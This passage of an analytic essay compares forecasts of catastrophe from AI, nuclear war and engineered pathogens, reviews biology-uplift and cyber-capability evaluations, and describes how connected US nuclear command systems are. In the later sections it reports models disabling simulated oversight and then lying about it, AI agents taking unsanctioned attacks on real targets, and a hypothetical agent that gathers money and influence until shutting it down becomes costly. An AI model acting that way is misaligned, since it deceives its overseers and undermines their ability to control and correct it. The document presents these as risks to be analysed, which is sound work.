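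In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Their highest estimate was 23% for war, followed by 22% for natural pandemics. They put AI at 10% and biological weapons at 2.2%. They gave no separate estimate for nuclear war, but listed it among the questions they would have liked to forecast if they had had more energy.

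Their working shows how different the evidence is from one danger to the next. For natural pandemics they could start from history. Four pandemics in the past hundred years suggest a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or about 34%, in any ten, and they then lowered this because medicine has improved. For AI they had nothing similar. One forecaster started with a 40% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% with it and 20% without it:

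0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

All three inputs are guesses. The six individual answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and their simple average is 17%. Samotsvety instead converted each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean and converted back, which gives 9.7%. This is a respectable way to combine forecasts, but it gives low answers more influence than a simple average does, and here it nearly halves the result.

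### How the threshold changes the ranking

| Estimate | Period | Threshold | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2024 | Ten years | Over a million direct deaths in one year | 10% | 2.2% | No estimate (all war: 23%) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
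| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | A hundred years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The ranking depends on the threshold. The superforecasters think nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but that AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives about a one-in-six chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with about one in fifty for a nuclear catastrophe. The low nuclear figure fits the crop models, in which even the largest war leaves about a billion people alive.

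Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed the same pattern in about 2023. They gave AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens roughly equal chances, just under 10% each, of killing a tenth of humanity this century. They put the chance of killing 95% of humanity at about 7% for AI, 0.9% for pathogens and 0.4% for nuclear war. Metaculus forecasts have since fallen. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated 2026) gives the site's March 2026 estimate of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

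The ranking of the three risks is partly unknown at the threshold of a million deaths. In Samotsvety's table, AI is well ahead of biological weapons, but nuclear war is included in the 23% for all wars, so the table doesn't show whether it ranks above or below AI's 10%. Even the smallest modelled war between India and Pakistan would directly kill many times more than a million people. Samotsvety's figures cover ten years while the tournament's run to 2100, so only the order within each row can be compared, not the levels.

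In the tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight, but both groups consider it about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Experts think extinction from pathogens is nearly twice as likely as extinction from nuclear war, while superforecasters think it is about one-seventh as likely.

LeCun's remark that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust has some support if doom means extinction, since the superforecasters consider a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity about ten times as likely as extinction from AI. That support disappears if both dangers are held to the same death toll. Even at a tenth of humanity, where nuclear war is the more likely cause, the superforecasters give AI about half the probability of nuclear war, which is more than a small addition to the risk.

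### Counting the same event twice

All these figures depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. If an AI designed a pathogen and an army released it during a world war, Samotsvety, which gives a nearly identical example, would count the event under AI, biological weapons and a third world war. Because the categories overlap, adding their probabilities doesn't give the total risk. They sum to about 98%, but the chance that at least one of the disasters happens is much lower. The estimate for war, for instance, already includes a third world war.

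A small invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the coming century, 30 of which contain a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity:

- in 10, a nuclear war begins without any help from AI;
- in 6, a nuclear war begins because an AI system gave a false warning;
- in 2, people make and release a pathogen without AI;
- in 8, people make and release a pathogen that they could not have designed without AI;
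- in 4, an AI acting on its own kills people by some other means.

| Invented example | Counted by what kills people | Counted under AI if AI was necessary | Counted in every category that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pathogens | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| AI | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sum | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Each column covers the same futures, and the true total is always 3%. AI ranks last if we count by what kills people and first if we count by whether AI was necessary. Samotsvety's rule gives the larger figure for every technology, but the sum is 1.4 percentage points too high because it counts twice the 1.4% of futures that belong to two categories.

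Even whether AI was "necessary" for a disaster is hard to judge. The two countries in the false-warning case might have gone to war a year later over something else, in which case AI changed the date of the disaster more than its probability. An investigator would have to work out what would have happened without the AI, and a nuclear war might leave nobody able to do that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel split in 2026 over how much of the total risk to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the main dangers from other sources exist independently of AI. The two-thirds figure therefore depends partly on what panelists expect to happen and partly on which catastrophes they choose to attribute to AI.

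Ord's figures have a similar problem. MichaelA's forum review, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, asks what Ord's category of "unaligned artificial intelligence" contains. Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes control. It is not clear whether his 1 in 10 also covers an AI that makes a terrible mistake while trying to obey, faithfully serves a tyrant, or makes nuclear deterrence less stable. If it leaves some of these out, the total risk from AI could be higher than 1 in 10. A plague designed with AI might also be counted in his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

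How to count catastrophes depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine capacity to build needs to know how likely a plague is, whether people or AI designed it. A legislature deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how many disasters would not happen without it, including those that kill with nuclear weapons or disease. The argument from isolation is about the risk AI adds, so the second count is the relevant one. An estimate that covers only an AI acting alone would make the argument look stronger than it is.

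### What history can and cannot show

The usual way to estimate a rare danger is to count how often it has happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that human extinction would take events that have been extremely rare or have never happened, which leaves deep uncertainty about any number. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers estimating AI risk by extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. The answer would probably be very low, but there are too few deaths for a good trend, and it would describe existing AI rather than the future systems people are worried about.

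An estimate made without a base rate should have wide error bars, but it need not be low. In the spring of 1945, nobody could have calculated a base rate for deaths from atomic bombs, and that August two of them killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Nuclear war has a longer record, but that record rules out only very high estimates of the annual risk. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of use were a constant *p* per year, the probability of 81 years without use would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This is 44% when *p* is 1%, and it falls to 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, only when *p* reaches about 3.6%. An annual chance of 3.6% would make nuclear use before 2100 about 93% likely.

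A central estimate does not narrow things much. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little or no history, gives the chance of at least one event in the next *n* years, after *N* years without any, as

*n* / (*N* + *n* + 1).

With 81 years since the last nuclear attack and 74 left until 2100, the formula gives a 74/156, or 47%, chance that somebody uses at least one nuclear weapon by then. The superforecasters' 4% is the chance of a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. For both estimates to hold, about one such use in twelve would have to grow into a catastrophe, and history provides no data for estimating that fraction. The formula also treats every year since 1945 alike, although arsenals, alliances and warning systems have changed enormously.

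The historical record is even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on a history in which humanity died out. Humanity's survival through the Cold War is therefore poor evidence that the chance of extinction was small. Physical models of what a nuclear war would do provide better evidence.

### Whether Ord's figures are too high

Ord's critics think his numbers for both engineered pandemics and AI are much too high. They argue that a pandemic could cause extinction only through a long chain of unlikely events. Somebody would have to find a pathogen far deadlier than any known one that spreads easily between people. The Zaire strain of Ebola kills about 90% of the people it infects, but losing 90% of humanity would still leave 800 million people alive. The makers would have to test the pathogen on many people without anyone noticing, and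 it would then have to spread despite quarantine and medicine in every country.

The critics also doubt that biologists can improve one property of a pathogen without making another worse. Ord discusses an experiment in which researchers adapted a strain of bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Bird flu has killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but none of the ferrets that caught the adapted virus through the air died, and the virus spread less efficiently than the pandemic flu of 2009. Few people would want an engineered pathogen as a weapon anyway. To use a secret plague as a deterrent, a state would have to prove that it exists, which would help other countries prepare a defence.

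These are good reasons to doubt that today's biologists could exterminate humanity, and they agree with the calculation of survivors in the previous section. They are weaker against Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which covers a hundred years of further progress in biology. His estimate also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a pathogen would not have to reach every island. The critics reply that progress also produces better tests, drugs and vaccines, and that far more people work on stopping disease than on causing it. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Given that uncertainty, the hundredfold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by disease is about what one would expect.

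The critics note that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. They expected far too much progress in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s, but more recently they have expected too little. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059. In the survey from late 2024, it was 2042. A 17-year revision in a little over two years shows that these forecasts are unreliable, but because the date moved earlier, it doesn't support the view that AI is far off.

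Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even this surprisingly precise. A commenter on the review explained that the factor of three probably comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, which can be off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. That would mean Ord was claiming to know the order of magnitude of each risk, which is a lot to claim about the end of the world.

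Ranking dangers by uncertain estimates also tends to put an overestimate at the top. Suppose ten dangers are equally likely and someone estimates each with a large random error. The danger with the largest upward error will top the list. This effect is strongest when the errors are large compared with the real differences between dangers, and the errors are probably largest for AI. That is a reason to lower the top figure, but nobody knows how large the errors are, and therefore how far to lower it. Nor does the effect show whether AI is the greatest danger or only the most overestimated one.

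### Anchoring and selection

People who have no evidence of their own tend to stay close to a number they have already heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The paper attributes the agreement largely to training data, which include published surveys, and to the way developers trained the models to behave, so agreement from more models would add no evidence about the risk.

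Human forecasters may do a milder version of the same thing. MichaelA admits to moving substantially towards Ord's numbers just because they were Ord's. Later estimates could resemble Ord's because he was about right or because his book influenced the forecasters. But anchoring cannot fully explain the estimates, because participants in the 2022 tournament saw one another's numbers for months, had incentives to persuade one another, and still did not converge.

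The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to answer surveys about them. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argued that someone who expects AGI to be far away has less reason to become such a leader, and that people worried mainly about AI's present harms were unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, and 42% of the tournament's experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

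AI Impacts' surveys are less exposed to this objection because they invite everyone who has published at certain leading conferences and journals, but only about 10% of those invited in December 2024 replied. For the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most were similar. This eases concern about bias by age or country of work, for example, but it cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four differently worded questions in 2023 produced similar medians, three at 5% and one at 10%. The result therefore does not seem to depend on one odd phrase, though it could still reflect who chose to reply.

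Selection can also lower survey estimates. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented in its sample because those companies publish less than they used to. Some of the most alarming public estimates come from their staff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Perhaps knowing more would make them more concerned, or perhaps people who aren't concerned see no reason to read the research.

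The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so neither the experts' specialist knowledge nor the superforecasters' better-known record is a reason to prefer the experts' high estimates of risk or the superforecasters' low ones. Skill at forecasting three years ahead may in any case have little to do with skill at forecasting the year 2100.

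### Whether governments should use the numbers

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should give no weight to forecasts of extinction from AI. It accepts that waiting for concrete evidence could mean waiting too long, but points out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, spend little effort on the risk of alien invasion. The RAND team that looked for an extinction scenario gave no probabilities because it doubted they would help policymakers.

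The alien example shows how widely estimates can vary when forecasters have no evidence. Samotsvety's forecasters gave estimates from 0.00000025% to 0.1%, a 400,000-fold range. The same group's estimates for AI differed by a factor of 40, which is still enormous but suggests that the forecasters had at least some shared evidence.

Governments also want comparisons of this kind. A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The resulting report, RAND (2024), covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change. A government that refuses to compare these risks will still have to divide its money among them, and will do so based on unstated guesses.

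A rough estimate can be good enough when every plausible figure leads to the same decision. The superforecasters' 0.38% is among the lowest serious estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but with eight billion people it still means about 30 million expected deaths. That alone would justify substantial spending on prevention if it worked. The estimates are much less useful for decisions that depend on their exact size, such as whether to give up most of the benefits of AI to avoid the risk, because 0.38% and 10% could reasonably lead to opposite answers.

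## Routes from AI to catastrophe that need no nuclear weapons

The superforecasters of 2022 thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. That makes sense only if AI could cause extinction without nuclear weapons, which premise 1 of the argument from isolation denies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses bioterrorism, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control, and *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) names much the same dangers. None of these dangers requires access to a missile. They differ greatly in how much damage they could do and how good the evidence is.

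### Biology

A language model can't do physical laboratory work, so its contribution to a biological weapon would be knowledge. Much of the knowledge that matters in a laboratory is about what to do when an experiment fails, which people normally learn from years of practice. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Models have kept a wide lead since. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, while experts scored 31%.

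In an August 2025 test, however, all the OpenAI models tested did worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates at finding the mistakes in 108 altered laboratory protocols (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

Answering questions is also different from helping an untrained person do the work. The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modeled the work of making a virus. Half had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched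 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that this result surprised most of the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists they had asked to predict it.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
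|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

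The effect is much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

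Smaller studies have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant benefit from Claude 3, and a laboratory study of eight people that also found none. A trial of the later Claude Opus 4 found a 2.53-fold improvement.

Developers had to decide what to do before most of this evidence existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes what three of them concluded in 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning version as "high capability" in biology as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think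 triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. None of the three had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. But they had lost their main reason for thinking a novice couldn't, which, METR explains, was that earlier models scored below experts on biology tests.

Safeguards of this kind are much less effective for open-weight models, because anyone can download the model files and remove the protections. The developer cannot recall the files after release.

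An attacker would still face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would also need an organism far more dangerous than any in the trial, and a way to release it. But the trial's main obstacle, a lack of laboratory skill, would not stop a state programme or a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. METR says that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run.

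After seeing the trial's result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The size of that increase seems sensible, because laboratory skill is one of several barriers, and removing it would increase the danger by less than the gain in skill.

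The evidence so far suggests that AI has lowered the barriers to knowledge a good deal and the practical barriers only a little.

### Power, water and hospitals

Waterworks, power stations and hospitals depend on computers, many of which staff and suppliers can reach remotely. An attacker who gets in may be able to stop pumps, cut off power or lock doctors out of patient records. AI can search software for flaws, write attack code and map an unfamiliar network.

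The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these skills on simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten. In three of ten attempts, that version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial equipment that no model had finished before.

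AI models have quickly become better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend too.

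AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders, the AI starts with access to the network, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The International AI Safety Report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks with many stages. For undefended networks, that finding was out of date within months. The report also identified no real attack that AI had conducted from start to finish, and criminals still seem to be directing their own operations. Researchers at Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 7,500 cases of cyber-extortion in the first nine months of 2026. None of those they analysed was fully automated, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*,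 a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article.

The clearest real case comes from Mexico, where an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server linking that network to the industrial systems, identified the server as a valuable target without being told what it was, and tried long lists of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that anyone reached the controls.

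Dragos concludes that AI made the attacker faster and supplied expertise the attacker lacked, but provided no new technique. It also says that it does not see AI systems causing disruption by themselves in practice. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it has no commercial reason to play them down. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reported an active campaign against American energy, water and agricultural businesses.

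Cyberattacks on infrastructure have so far done limited physical harm. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* finds that no cyberattack in the United States has blacked out the grid, taken control of a gas pipeline or put contaminated water into anyone's tap. In January 2024, intruders made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. A few weeks earlier, staff at a pumping station in Pennsylvania disconnected a hacked controller and ran the station by hand.

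An attack can do more damage when many sites share a weakness. In October 2026 hackers got into internet-connected refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and heated some cabinets to 50°C, which spoiled food and reportedly started fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nobody has confirmed any use of AI. But AI is good at searching for one flaw that recurs in thousands of places.

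Even so, a global catastrophe by this route would require a far worse blackout than those usually described as large. Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?*, an alarmist newsletter, takes its large example from GovAI, a research organization. In that example, a week-long blackout cuts off 100 million people and costs $100 billion. To kill a million people, an outage would probably have to last much longer, so that clean water, medicines and food ran short faster than other regions could send them. Killing a tenth of humanity would take such failures on several continents at once. Repair crews and manual controls make this harder, and an attacker would have to keep undoing the repairs or destroy equipment that takes months to replace. An AI that kept attacking might do so, but no published test comes close to showing it. This route alone is fairly unlikely to make Premise 1 false. It is more dangerous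 combined with another, because a country without power would cope badly with a pandemic.

### Money, hired help and authority

The remaining route is growing dependence on AI, which need not involve an attack. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a budget and an account to run its purchasing. The agent does well and gets a larger budget. It hires people online for physical work, and they have little reason to ask who is paying. After it has been right many times, managers stop checking its decisions, and other firms and then public agencies do the same. If the agent's aims turn out to conflict with theirs, switching it off would by then stop wages, deliveries and perhaps the electricity supply.

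Each of these steps could be lawful, and the company's owners might welcome every one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI agents that work tirelessly turn capital into labour, so that power depends on how many AI chips someone has. An AI with money could therefore buy computing time and run more copies of itself, whereas a human conspirator would have to recruit people and keep them loyal.

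The International AI Safety Report says loss of control requires AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, are inclined to do it, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Opportunity includes permission to make payments, open accounts and communicate with other systems, which a purchasing agent needs. The report says present systems lack the necessary capabilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from surprises. They could not reliably copy themselves to new hardware because they failed at steps such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of doing so, but they usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

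The report found that the length of task agents can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. AISI's newer estimate, based on METR's data on software tasks, is a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The 32-step network takeover also required the kind of long plan that agents used to abandon halfway. On inclination, Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by two newer models during a test, including attacks on real people and organizations, though AISI knew of no resulting harm.

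*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but says that evidence of the component abilities is growing. It takes this judgement from the International AI Safety Report, so it is not independent confirmation. The judgement is probably still right, because completing a simulated attack in some of ten attempts is far short of evading every government and company that wants to shut a system down. But planning over long periods was one of the main abilities that AI systems lacked, and they have since improved at it.

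The International AI Safety Report's assessment of capabilities also covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. The report distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer govern important decisions. Passive loss of control requires no deception or self-copying, only systems useful enough for people to depend on. The purchasing agent's rise involves mostly passive loss of control until someone tries to switch the agent off.

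Direct evidence about that rise is thin. The Singapore Consensus lists warning signs that researchers track, such as self-copying, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement, but not an AI's ability to accumulate money and influence over several years. There are also good reasons to doubt that such a rise would succeed. Owners can cut budgets, banks can freeze accounts, and competing firms with their own AI systems would resist a rival that grew too strong. Some experts consider loss of control implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their case is strongest when one company depends on one agent, and weaker if a whole economy depends on similar systems, because regaining control would then be expensive for everybody and each firm would prefer that others went first.

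Losing control in this way would not even need a demonstration of force like the bombing of Rotterdam.

### Depending on people and physical work

A sceptic can reply that all these routes, like RAND's extinction scenarios, depend on people and on slow physical work. Any of those people could refuse, make a mistake or call the police.

This is a serious reason to think catastrophe less likely, because the more helpers a plan needs, the more likely one of them is to give it away. Suppose each helper independently has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The probability that nobody reports a plan with *n* helpers is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% for 20 helpers and 0.6% for 100. The 5% is invented, but the pattern explains why a hidden gas industry is much harder to imagine than a hidden laboratory. It also suggests that defences would do the most good among people such as suppliers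 who can check who is ordering dangerous materials.

AI's dependence on people and physical work is not a reason to accept premise 1, which concerns how bad the worst outcome would be. Nuclear weapons also depend on thousands of people to build, guard and maintain them, and on officials and crews to launch them, but that does not make nuclear war a minor event.

The obstacles also differ from one attacker to another. A government with its own laboratories has already overcome most of the practical difficulties that defeated Active Site's volunteers, and AI could still save it time. Helpers don't need to understand the project, since a technician or a courier usually sees only one part of it. In a gradual loss of control, the AI gains power through human cooperation. The sceptic is counting on the people who approve its budget and follow its advice to stop it, but they might see no reason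 to do so for years.

Premise 1 is true only in a narrower form. Nuclear war is the only one of these catastrophes for which enough weapons already exist, and it could kill hundreds of millions of people within days. No test or incident has shown that today's AI could do anything comparable by another route. But the premise is false as a claim about the worst that AI could ever do, because a sufficiently lethal pathogen could kill more people, and permanently losing control of AI could end humanity's prospects without a war.

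An air gap around nuclear missiles would not stop an AI from ordering laboratory supplies or paying a contractor. Other targets, such as water plants, could not simply copy the military's precautions. Hammer writes that thirty years ago the computers that ran a water plant could be used only on site, and changing the dose of chemicals meant walking into the building. Operators now check the plant from home and suppliers log in from other states, because remote access lets two people do work that used to take six.

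## How isolated nuclear command systems are

Premise 2 of the argument from isolation is that the armed forces have not connected the systems that control nuclear weapons to outside networks, whereas water companies have connected their plants. This is roughly true of the weapons themselves but much less true of the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders. Nearly all the public evidence is about the United States, and even there the details that would settle the question are secret.

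Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that warn of an attack and carry nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites estimates of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes them as a patchwork that the armed services built up over decades, each adding what its own missions needed.

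NC3 has to meet two conflicting requirements. Crews must always be able to carry out a genuine order from the president, even during a nuclear war, and nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate a weapon without one. Isolation helps with the second requirement because it leaves fewer ways to insert a false order. It makes the first harder to meet because the president needs many connections, including spares, to reach a submarine in the Pacific after the first explosions. A completely isolated NC3 would be useless, so premise 2 depends on whether NC3 connects anywhere to networks that an outside AI could reach.

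### From the sensors to the president

If another country launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes and radio the data to the ground. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles in flight. Warning officers would check whether the satellites and radars agreed, because the two work on different physical principles and the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Specialists call this "dual phenomenology".

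The satellites and their ground stations communicate over military radio links, so there is no air gap between them in the strict sense. Sensors also have to accept signals from outside to detect anything, and those signals can be faked without breaking into a computer. For example, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, describes how American operators fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba in the early 1960s to test the radars and their crews.

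Next, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the satellite and radar data with reports from detectors of nuclear explosions, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it is, they bring senior commanders and the president into a series of conference calls over secure networks. *On the Precipice*, a study by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they may have only 15 to 30 minutes before missiles from another continent arrive. This whole stage is networked because the people involved are in different places. Some of the radars also serve missile defence. Outsiders do not know how firmly the military separates these networks from its other networks. The rules for certifying NC3 equipment presumably specify this, but they are classified.

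### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him, then chooses a strike option. Hackers cannot alter the card, so proving identity is one of the most isolated steps in the chain, although the president still needs a telephone or radio to read out the codes.

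Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, turn the decision into a short encrypted text, the Emergency Action Message. They send it by several routes at once, including ordinary military radio and satellites hardened against nuclear explosions. Aircraft trailing long wire antennas relay it to submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater.

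Premise 2 fits these routes badly. Cortino and Murphy write that NC3's communications depend on both government and commercial infrastructure, and that some links are simple telephone lines while others are highly classified. Hays notes that, in practice, the hardened satellites mostly carry conventional military traffic. A cable run by a company is not behind an air gap. Encryption makes it very hard for someone with access to the cable to read or forge messages, but that person could still delay or block them.

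The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold. At least two people have to confirm the order and act on it, and no one knows enough to arm or launch a weapon alone. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Pentagon publishes almost nothing about how modern locks work.

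Submarines come closest to the isolation that premise 2 describes. Unal and Lewis mention a common claim that a submerged submarine is air-gapped. It still receives radio, so it does not quite meet the strict definition, but hostile software would be hard to deliver through a slow broadcast of short coded messages. The submarine is more exposed in port, where technicians plug in digital equipment to test and repair it. Published accounts disagree even on basic procedure. Unal and Lewis say that an American submarine must surface to validate an order received at an unexpected time, whereas Hays says that submarines stay submerged because surfacing would give away their position.

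The land-based missiles have their own network. In 2010 a hardware fault cut off communication with 50 missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, which was possible only because cables connect the missiles to the officers who control them. Goldstein and Salib's statement that the weapons "are not networked" is therefore wrong if it means that they have no connections at all, but much easier to defend if it means that they are not on a public network. Unal and Lewis repeat a claim that the missile silos have vulnerabilities linked to an internet connection, but their source is a 2017 newspaper opinion piece by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer. That is weak evidence for such an important claim, and neither Hays nor Cortino and Murphy repeat it.

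### Protections that are not air gaps

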